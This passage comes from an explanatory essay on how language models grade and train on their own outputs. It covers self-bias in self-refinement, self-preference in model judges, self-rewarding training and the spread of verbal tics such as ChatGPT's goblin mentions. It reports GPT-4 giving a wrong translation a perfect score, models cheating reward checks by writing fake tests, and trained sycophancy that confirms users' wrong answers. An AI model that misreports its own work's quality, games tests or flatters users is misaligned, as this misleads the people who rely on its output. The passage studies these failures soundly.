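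Self-bias grew in all three tasks. For most translations, the "true" score came from a program that compares a translation with a human one. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before and after the ten rounds. Measured against those scores, GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations. The exact figures are uncertain because they rely on one rater and 50 sentences per model, but the automatic scores showed the same pattern.

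One of the Yoruba sentences is about four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. The table shows the main part of GPT-4's translation in each version.

| Version | GPT-4's wording | GPT-4's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −10 | −12 |
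| Second revision | "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | 0 | −11 |

In all three versions, the animals acquire the disease instead of losing it, and an age of four months becomes a count of four rats. GPT-4 identified serious errors in the first draft, changed a few words mostly unrelated to those errors, and then gave itself a perfect score.

Xu and colleagues repeated the exercise with feedback from InstructScore, a program that had access to the human translation. It identified the location, type and severity of each error but did not supply the right words. After two revisions, GPT-4 translated the details about the mice, their age and their recovery correctly, and the human score was −1. GPT-4 was therefore able to produce a much better translation, and the problem was the grading. This method isn't available to someone who has no human translation for comparison.

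An automatic measure of style found that the translations became more fluent and easier to understand over the ten rounds, but they did not become more accurate. A grader that gives fluent translations higher accuracy scores would produce this result, but so might a model that tends to polish whatever it rewrites, and the study can't distinguish the two. In the dispute over lexical bias, it is similarly unclear whether real words are common among slips because a check lets them through or because production favours them.

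Some of the growth in bias would also occur with a grader that was right on average. Suppose a model writes k drafts of equal quality, and its score for each is 1 point too high or 1 point too low, at random. If it keeps the draft with the highest score, the average error in that score is

1 − 2^(1−k)

If drafts are equally good and each score is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, the highest score overstates quality by an average of 0 points for one draft, 0.5 for two and 0.875 for four. Accepting a revision only when its score rises has a similar effect, because it favors revisions whose scores are too high by chance. Selection can't explain the bias of 8.06 in GPT-4's first drafts, since none had happened yet, but it probably explains part of the later rise.

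### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own text above equally good text by others. A model can overrate its own work without showing self-preference, because a lenient grader overrates everything. Many studies have therefore had a model choose between its own answer and another model's, and counted how often it chose its own even though the other was better.

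Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this count is misleading. It includes only questions that the judge answered badly, and a model that can't answer a question is likely to be poor at judging answers to it. The judge may have to guess between two answers, and some of those guesses will land on its own wrong answer by chance rather than favouritism.

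Their control keeps the question and the better answer the same, and replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. Self-preference is whatever remains after subtraction:

Excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4%, which is 23.3 percentage points higher than the 42.1% it gave other models' wrong answers. The table shows how much such results vary.

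| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer (%) | Excess over another model's (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general instructions | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, programming | 15.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, poor judging accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies would have reported, and only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

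The real share of self-preference varies by model, so the average of a tenth doesn't apply to each one. More than a third of Llama-3.3-70B's original self-preference figure remained on MMLU. GPT-4 was more likely to choose another model's bad summary than its own, which counts as a reduction of over 100% and raises the average reduction.

The control also assumes that the two wrong answers are about equally tempting. When Roytburg and colleagues used only other models' answers with the same wrong conclusion as the judge's, they got similar results with more uncertainty. That is reassuring for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It is harder to tell when two summaries or two responses to open-ended instructions are equally bad, and for those tasks other language models judged which answer was worse.

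Despite the 89.6% figure, a model that picks its own wrong answer two times in three is a bad grader for a correction loop, whatever the reason. The remedy depends on the reason. Hiding who wrote the answer can remove favouritism, but fixing poor judging requires a grader that knows more about the question. Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict did not reliably help, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more when they did so.

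### "Your own selection"

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated authorship from writing style by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a fixed list of 200. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made them.

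Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that put more than four fifths of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. After these changes, the average preference was 0.003 points. The result doesn't rule out self-preference for prose, because a list of ingredients gives a model much less to recognise its own work by.

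Next, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and showed them to that judge again, labelled either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Half the labels were false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, regardless of who had made it. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered their scores for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the "own" scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the "other" scores.

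The effect was smaller on 90 research proposals, which models scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and novelty by slightly more, but lowered feasibility by about 0.1. The label's effect evidently depends on the criterion, though nobody has explained why feasibility scores fell.

Changing the label that says who wrote an answer changes the model's verdict, even when the content stays the same. Moving a wrong claim to a different chat role has a similar effect. A self-refinement prompt that begins "Here is your previous answer" supplies such a label. Leaving it out takes no extra work, but no one has tested whether that improves grading in a real correction loop.

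### Attempts to remove the bias

Models differ in whether they favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within a quarter of a point of each other out of ten. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer, whichever came first, in 74% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%.

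Each judge's comparison figure comes from pairs written by other models, where either answer could serve as the target. It is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for judges that pick whichever answer comes first. It doesn't correct for preferences about the answers themselves, so a judge that rates long answers higher and also writes long answers would still appear to favour itself.

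Yang and colleagues had four models choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority, which reduced their bias by 31.5% on average. More than half of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. The instruction probably makes it harder for one attractive feature to determine the overall choice.

A stronger intervention, steering the model's hidden states, did more damage. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B as the model compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They used other models' judgments as the standard for which summary was better. Reminding the judge about self-preference in the prompt reversed none of its unjustified choices, whereas the best steering reversed 97% of them. But that steering also reversed at least 47% of the cases in which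 the judge had rightly preferred its own summary. In terms of the four outcomes of a check, the hit rate was excellent but the false-alarm rate was far too high. Steering made the model less likely to choose its own summary, but not much better at recognizing when it should.

### Grades that choose the training data

In self-rewarding training, a model learns from the grades it gives its own answers. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). The model writes several answers to each request, usually four, and scores them against written criteria. Training then makes the highest-scoring answer more likely relative to the lowest. The improved model writes and grades the next batch, so ideally its answers and its grading both improve.

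Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B for three rounds. GPT-4 judged its answers better than GPT-4 Turbo's in 9.9% of comparisons after the first round and 20.4% after the third. Its own grades also agreed slightly more often with human rankings as training went on. But its average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and model judges tend to favour longer answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better content.

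In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Tianhao Wu and colleagues also had the model grade its own grading, and tried to keep its answers from growing longer. The win rate of Llama-3-8B rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of the same test that adjusts for length, so length doesn't explain all of the improvement from this kind of training. Both results still come from another language model grading open-ended answers, which is weaker evidence than a solved problem or a passed test.

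Xu and colleagues examined the selection step without training a model on the results. Three open models each translated Yoruba sentences several times and kept the translation they scored highest. LLaMA2-7B's bias rose from 8.75 with one translation per sentence to 20.9 with the best of 32. Mixtral's rose from 12.4 to 18.5, and that of DeepSeek's model from 14.8 to 18.5. Choosing from more candidates gives a model more chances to find a good translation, but also to find one it badly overrates.

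When a model chooses among its own drafts, the danger is poor judging, which Roytburg and colleagues found to be a larger problem than self-preference. Self-preference in the strict sense can't distort the choice, because the model wrote every candidate. But if the model overrates fluent mistranslations, too many of them will be selected for training, and it will learn to write more. Because the same weights write and grade, the next grader may be no better at noticing these errors. In self-distillation, too, a teacher that changes along with its student can reinforce the student's faults.

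### Choosing a grader

If a program can check the outcome, it is usually the best grader, because how well the answer reads doesn't affect the grade. But it misses any fault it doesn't check for. In Xu and colleagues' writing task, a simple search showed whether a text contained all 30 required words. A text could pass and still make no sense, so a model trained on that grade alone might learn to just list the words.

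When no program can check a draft, a different model is often a better judge than the one that wrote it, but only if it is good at the task. A second model that would have made the same mistake is likely to approve it. A model's reputation is a poor guide to how well it judges. Of the 20 models Yang and colleagues tested, only three picked the clearly better of two answers at least 80% of the time and also showed little bias for or against their own. Several models that write better than those three were too biased. Models from the same family may also prefer similar answers, an effect this study did not separate from self-preference.

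A model can reasonably grade its own drafts when checking is much easier than writing, as when a draft must meet a list of explicit conditions. The grading prompt should leave out who wrote the draft and ask about accuracy separately from style. Even then, a higher score is weak evidence of a better draft if the loop keeps revising until the score goes up.

Human raters are still the standard for judging most open-ended work, but they are expensive and don't always agree. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers, about 4 cents per answer, and estimated that using three human raters per answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. When three experts sorted some of the closest cases into groups of equal quality, their agreement was substantial but far from complete.

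It is cheaper to let a model grade everything and have people regrade a random sample. The sample should include drafts the model has selected as well as its first attempts, because selection makes overrating worse. GPT-4 overrated its first-draft translations by 8 points and the versions it finally chose by nearly 15.

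## Training a model on its own text

Self-training means training a model on text that it, or its predecessor, produced. When developers use grades to choose that text, the grader's preferences can shape every later version of the model. Self-training can pass on habits as well as skills, including verbal tics, the best documented of which so far involves goblins. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need." A single "delve" doesn't qualify, because a tic shows up only across many comparable texts or over a long conversation.

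### How goblins got into ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increase did not look especially alarming at the time.

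Creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found where they clustered. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy", whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response of any other kind:

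(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Some of this gap may come from users, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more about fantasy games. But OpenAI also found a cause in training. It had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to follow personality instructions, with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. An audit compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs containing these words higher.

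The audit doesn't prove that the word itself caused the extra reward, because playful answers are more likely to mention goblins and the reward was supposed to favour playful answers. Either way, training on that reward would make mentions of goblins more common.

The developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was in use, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Mentions without the prompt started from a much lower level, so they were still few after the rise.

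OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model writes "goblin" more often. Developers then use some of the model's outputs as examples for further fine-tuning, which makes the word even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

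OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking once Nerdy was gone. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, the developers added an instruction to Codex, their coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which banned mentions of creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query."

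GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins are what one would expect if reused outputs carried the habit from one model to the next. However, OpenAI reports no experiment that separates the effect of reuse from the habit's direct spread during reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### When a habit spreads beyond its prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 prompts, producing 120 trained models. To measure how confined a habit was, they took its rate under the training prompt and subtracted its average rate under the other prompts.

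A habit was more confined to the prompt it was learned under if that prompt, before training, moved the model's hidden states further from their values under the default prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant" confined habits only a little. Llama mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under that prompt and in 51% under the others.

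When a model was taught to mention goblins under a prompt called Playful Mentor, which sounds much like Nerdy, the habit mostly stayed under that prompt, with a difference of 62 percentage points. Part of the apparent conflict with the ChatGPT case comes from the measures. Zhao and colleagues measured an absolute difference, while mentions in ChatGPT grew by a similar proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Two thirds of ChatGPT's goblin mentions still came from 2.5% of its responses, so that habit was also fairly confined in absolute terms.

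A penalty can confine a habit further. It keeps the model's answers under its default prompt close to those of the original model:

Loss = loss on the training examples + KL( P_original(· | default prompt, x) ‖ P_new(· | default prompt, x) )

With this penalty, Llama's goblin rate under the other prompts fell from 51% to 6%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 64%. Zhao and colleagues tried a similar penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems where the model could cheat by writing its own fake test. Cheating fell from about half of the answers to almost none, even under the training prompt, and most of the gain in accuracy remained. They did not try the penalty with a rewarded style, which would be the closest match to the ChatGPT case.

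### Why selection matters

A toy model shows how a slight preference can build up. In each round, a model writes many outputs, a grader keeps some of them, and the next version learns to write like the ones that were kept. Let p be the share of outputs with a tic, a the share of those outputs that the grader keeps, and b the share it keeps of all the others. The odds of the tic, p ÷ (1 − p), then change as follows:

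new odds = old odds × a ÷ b

Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs contain the tic, and the grader keeps 30% of outputs with it and 20% of outputs without it. That leaves 30 outputs with the tic and 1,980 without, so its share rises from 1% to about 1.5%, a change few readers would notice. But if these rates stay the same, the odds that an output contains the tic grow by half in every round.

| Round | Share with the tic, a ÷ b = 1.5 | Share with the tic, no selection |
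|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 7% | 1% |
| 10 | 37% | 1% |
| 15 | 82% | 1% |
| 20 | 97% | 1% |

With no selection, a equals b, and the expected share of outputs containing the tic stays at 1% for any number of rounds. The actual share would vary by chance, and a rare tic could easily disappear. If the next version learns from only 30 outputs, there is a 74% chance that none of them contains the tic.

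The grader only has to give slightly higher scores to outputs that happen to contain goblins, even if it doesn't reward the goblins themselves. A self-rewarding model might do this if it overrates its own fluent drafts. The toy model also assumes that this preference never changes, whereas real users would presumably tire of a tic long before it reached 97%.

The program that picks the tokens can also act as a selector, even when nobody grades the text. When a model chooses between two options, sampling at temperature T raises their odds to the power 1/T. If T is 0.9 and each version exactly reproduces the output frequencies of the last, an option used 60% of the time would reach 76% after ten rounds, and one used 1% of the time would practically disappear.

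### Traits that persist and traits that grow

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a model's traits grow stronger when it is trained on its own outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They used a small set of examples to give a model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, a mystical tone they called "bliss", and a superstitious optimism they called "lucky". The model then answered open-ended questions about everyday problems. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, used that copy's answers to train another fresh copy, and so on.

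Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each trait from 1 to 100 on answers to 12 test questions. A trait counted as amplified if its score in round four or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model given the trait.

Most traits held steady or faded. With enough examples, bliss persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. The few cases of growth were sensitive to small changes in training. In one setting, luckiness grew when the first model had learned the trait from 24 examples, but fell almost to zero when it had learned from 26. Roe and colleagues took several runs in which a trait had grown and repeated them with new random choices. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the first model, but in only one of 170 that retrained it. In a version where the models wrote free-form documents, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs.

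Preference training gave a different result. The method was direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same question. The preferred answer y⁺ came from the latest model and the rejected answer y⁻ from the original one. Each round continued from the latest weights and minimised this loss, averaged over the pairs:

Loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(y⁺) ÷ P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻) ÷ P₀(y⁻)) ] )

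P is the model in training, P₀ is the model at the start of the round, and σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)). β sets how strongly training keeps P close to P₀. Ordinary fine-tuning can at best make a model match its examples. The DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so DPO can push a trait beyond its level in the examples.

Bliss and luckiness grew over successive rounds and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth almost disappeared.

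This agrees with the toy model but is weak evidence about real users, because the experiment selects for the trait by always ranking the latest model's answer above the original's. Users who liked sycophantic answers might create similar pressure, though they could stop liking them at some point.

Amplified traits often made the text worse. One model ended up writing mostly emojis. Some sycophantic models remained fluent but fell into verbal tics such as "You're not just X, you're Y". In the preference runs, coherence scores usually stayed fairly high, but sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues regard this loss of quality as a natural deterrent to amplification. It would do little to prevent a habit of mentioning goblins, because one more mention hardly makes an answer less coherent.

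### Ten rounds of GPT-2

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, counted features of wording and grammar instead of judging traits. In each round, GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million weights, wrote 3,000 short texts and continued training on them. After ten rounds, the rates of 17 features had changed, some rising and others falling. The table shows eight of them.

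| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Discourse markers ("however", "moreover") | +126% |
| Regular past tense | +80% |
| Hedges ("perhaps", "somewhat") | +44% |
| Em dashes | +29% |
| Relative clauses | −28% |
| Passives | −56% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Exclamation marks | −99% |

These are large totals from modest steps. Discourse markers grew by an average of 8.5% per round, and question marks shrank by 22%.

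Liu argues that features fade faster when they require more layers of grammatical structure. For example, a passive needs an auxiliary verb and a rearranged sentence, whereas a writer can add "however" to almost any sentence. Across five models, this measure of depth correlated with how fast features faded (0.54). For GPT-2 alone, the correlation was 0.37, which was not statistically significant.

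Exclamation marks need no grammatical structure, yet their frequency fell the most. Liu suggests that they were too rare, at about 1.0 per thousand tokens, to start a cycle of growth. But hedges were almost as rare, at about 1.2 per thousand, and they grew.

The fall in question marks may also not generalise. All 32 prompts were openings of statements, which made questions less likely from the start, and the texts drifted towards essays. In another model, Pythia-1.4B, question marks rose by 44%.

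A control experiment shows that extra training alone does not cause the overall pattern. Liu trained GPT-2 the same way but with fresh human text in each round. Features that needed more structure no longer declined faster, and none of the 17 features drifted by more than about 5% per round.

### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a model changes when it simply copies itself. They differ in several ways at once.

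| | Roe and colleagues, copying | Roe and colleagues, preferences | Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (weights) | 1 to 70 billion | 4 billion | 124 million to 2.8 billion |
| Weights in each round | Mostly restarted | Continued or restarted | Continued |
| Deliberate selection | None | Latest model preferred | None |
| Measure | Strength of a trait | Strength of a trait | Counts of features |

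Model size is probably not the main explanation. The ranges of model sizes overlap between 1 and 3 billion weights, and the relation Liu found between structure and decline was strongest in the largest model. Training the same weights without restarting also doesn't seem to be enough to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model this way on its own documents and found no significant amplification.

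Sampling settings may matter more. In the main experiment, Liu used a temperature of 0.9, excluded the least likely tokens, and penalised tokens already in the text. In a shorter test of five rounds without these adjustments, the simplest features, which include discourse markers and em dashes, fell by about 11% on average instead of rising, while features that depend on clause structure fell by 26.5%. The 11% average also includes exclamation marks, so discourse markers may still have risen. Even so, the adjustments seem to have contributed to the growth in the main run. The penalty on repeated tokens may also explain why the share of different words in a 100-word stretch rose from 89% to 98%.

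The choice of measure probably matters too. A trait could remain stable while the model's wording changes. For example, a model might write "however" twice as often but get the same score for luckiness or sycophancy.

We can reasonably infer that copying tends to preserve a strong trait and that selection can make it grow. Prompts and sampling settings probably also select wording, but more weakly and unintentionally. To test this, researchers would need to apply both measures to the same models and change one condition at a time.

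### What a filter for right answers lets through

Developers can select a model's outputs for training by correctness rather than by preference. In STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and the developers keep the solutions that reach the right answer. When the model gets a problem wrong, it is given the answer and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The developers then train on the solutions that reached the right answer and repeat the process, restarting training from the original model each time.

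The filter prevents many wrong solutions from becoming training data. Its effect on a tic is given by the toy model, with

a ÷ b = P(right answer | tic) ÷ P(right answer | no tic)

If mentioning a goblin doesn't affect whether a solution is correct, filtering for correct answers leaves the share of solutions that mention one unchanged. If solutions containing "let me verify" are correct more often because the model is actually checking its work, the phrase will become more common, and the model may then also use it when it isn't checking anything.

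Correct examples can teach a model a bad habit. To test sycophancy, Zhao and colleagues used examples in which the user always proposes a correct solution and the model praises the user before solving the problem. The praise is always deserved, so checking the answers would reveal nothing wrong. After training under the Playful Mentor prompt, the model confirmed users' wrong solutions 26 percentage points more often under that prompt than under the others. Correct solutions can also teach a model to stop expressing useful doubt.

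### How post-training narrows style

Some post-training stages choose among a model's own outputs, so they can narrow its style even when nobody intends to copy old text. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of OLMo 32B, an open model, taken after pretraining, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Each version continued human-written stories from points between 40% and 90% of the way through.

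One measure was how unevenly a story moves between topics. Human writers often dwell on something for several sentences and then jump. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the pretrained model's continuations were 8% less uneven than the human originals. The gap grew to 15% after fine-tuning and about 22% by the end. Surprise and conflict also became less common, and neutral sentences more common. The stylistic differences between three sources of stories, from literary magazine fiction to a public website, shrank by more than 90% in the final model's continuations.

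The prompt format also changed between pretraining and fine-tuning, which may account for part of that drop. Li and colleagues can't tell which training data or rewards caused the changes.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) reports that post-training does not make models' style less human. The study compared 24 features in 13 models with human text, and found that "delve into" was on average 37 times as common in the models. It included four pairs of models before and after instruction training, and none of the differences within pairs was statistically significant. But the overuse score rose in three of the four pairs, and in one it went from 8 to 105 times the human rate. With so few pairs and averages that vary so much, the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also shows that some tics exist before post-training, because the highest rate for "delve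 into" came from a model that had only been pretrained.

### How speakers learn from their own words

People also learn from what they say. In the cartoon experiment, they made more errors on "window" after naming "curtain". A common explanation is that naming the curtain strengthens the connections from the features the two objects share to the word "curtain" and weakens those to "window". Burgess and Nozari reproduced the higher error rate by changing the relevant connections by only 8.5%.

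In its simplest form, this kind of learning follows the rule

Change in connection = learning rate × input × (target − activation)

Suppose a speaker means CAT, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the activation of "cat" is 0.7 and "dog" is 0.2. The target is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Learning strengthens the connections from shared features such as ANIMAL to "cat" and weakens those to "dog". Naming a cat therefore makes "cat" easier to say next time and its competitors harder, which is one way a habit could form.

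The target comes from what the speaker meant to say, so the rule strengthens "cat" even if the speaker says "dog" by mistake, provided the intention is still available. A model fine-tuned on its own outputs uses those outputs as its targets. If it wrote "dog" for a cat and no filter removed the sentence, training makes "dog" more likely.

Comparing speech with what the speaker meant to say helps much less with verbal tics, because someone who says "basically" in every other sentence usually means to say it. Hearing other people, who use the word less often and sometimes complain about it, may limit such habits, but this effect is hard to quantify, and it clearly doesn't eliminate them. Friends who spend a lot of time together also pick up one another's phrases, so hearing other people helps most when their habits are different.

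### Checking for drift

To tell whether a model overuses a word, developers need a human reference corpus that matches the model's output in genre and purpose. Mahapatra found that headings were 169 times as common in model text as in a general collection of human documents, but much of that gap may reflect the difference between a chatbot's answer and an ordinary web page. A fairer comparison would use human answers to similar questions. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* recommends comparing text written for similar purposes and audiences. The reference texts should also predate chatbots where possible, so that they don't contain the same tics.

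Developers should count each feature separately. In Liu's experiment, sentences became more complex by a standard measure and vocabulary became more varied even as questions and passives disappeared, so an overall diversity score could have shown an improvement. Developers should also keep separate counts for each system prompt or personality, since one that produces only 2.5% of responses can account for most of a problem. Rare tics require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5%, a developer needs about 7,700 outputs from each version of the model. A developer who tracks hundreds of words needs larger samples, or a second sample to confirm the result, because a few words will seem to become more common by chance.

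When a word does rise, developers can check whether a reward favours it:

Uplift = average of (reward with the tic − reward without it)

The OpenAI audit compared different outputs for the same task, which is a good way to find possible causes. A more direct test changes only the tic. If an answer scores higher with "there's a goblin in your cache" than with "there's a bug in your cache", the word itself raises the reward. If the scores are equal, the reward probably depends on something that tends to accompany goblins, such as a playful tone. Removing the word would then leave the cause in place, and the model could start overusing another creature's name.

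Filtering the training data has a similar weakness. It removes the listed words, including some legitimate uses, but may not remove the underlying habit. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that one model can pass a preference to another through data that never mention it.

Fresh human text can keep a tic rare if there is enough of it. In the toy model, suppose that human text makes up a share m of each round's training data and contains the tic 1% of the time. When a ÷ b is 1.5 and m is one half, the tic levels off at about 1.9% of outputs. When m is one fifth, it reaches 10% after ten rounds and eventually about 41%. The tic stays rare only if m is more than 1 − b ÷ a, which is one third here. The numbers depend on the assumptions, but they show why a small amount of human text may only slow the growth. Removing the preference for the tic is more effective because that preference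 drives the growth.

Developers can also restart from an earlier model instead of continuing from the latest one. This nearly eliminated amplification in Roe and colleagues' preference experiments, but it does not remove a trait that is already in the data. In their copying experiments, bliss persisted through 20 rounds even though only the training examples passed from one round to the next. To remove a trait by restarting, developers therefore need a model from before the trait appeared and training data that no longer contain it.
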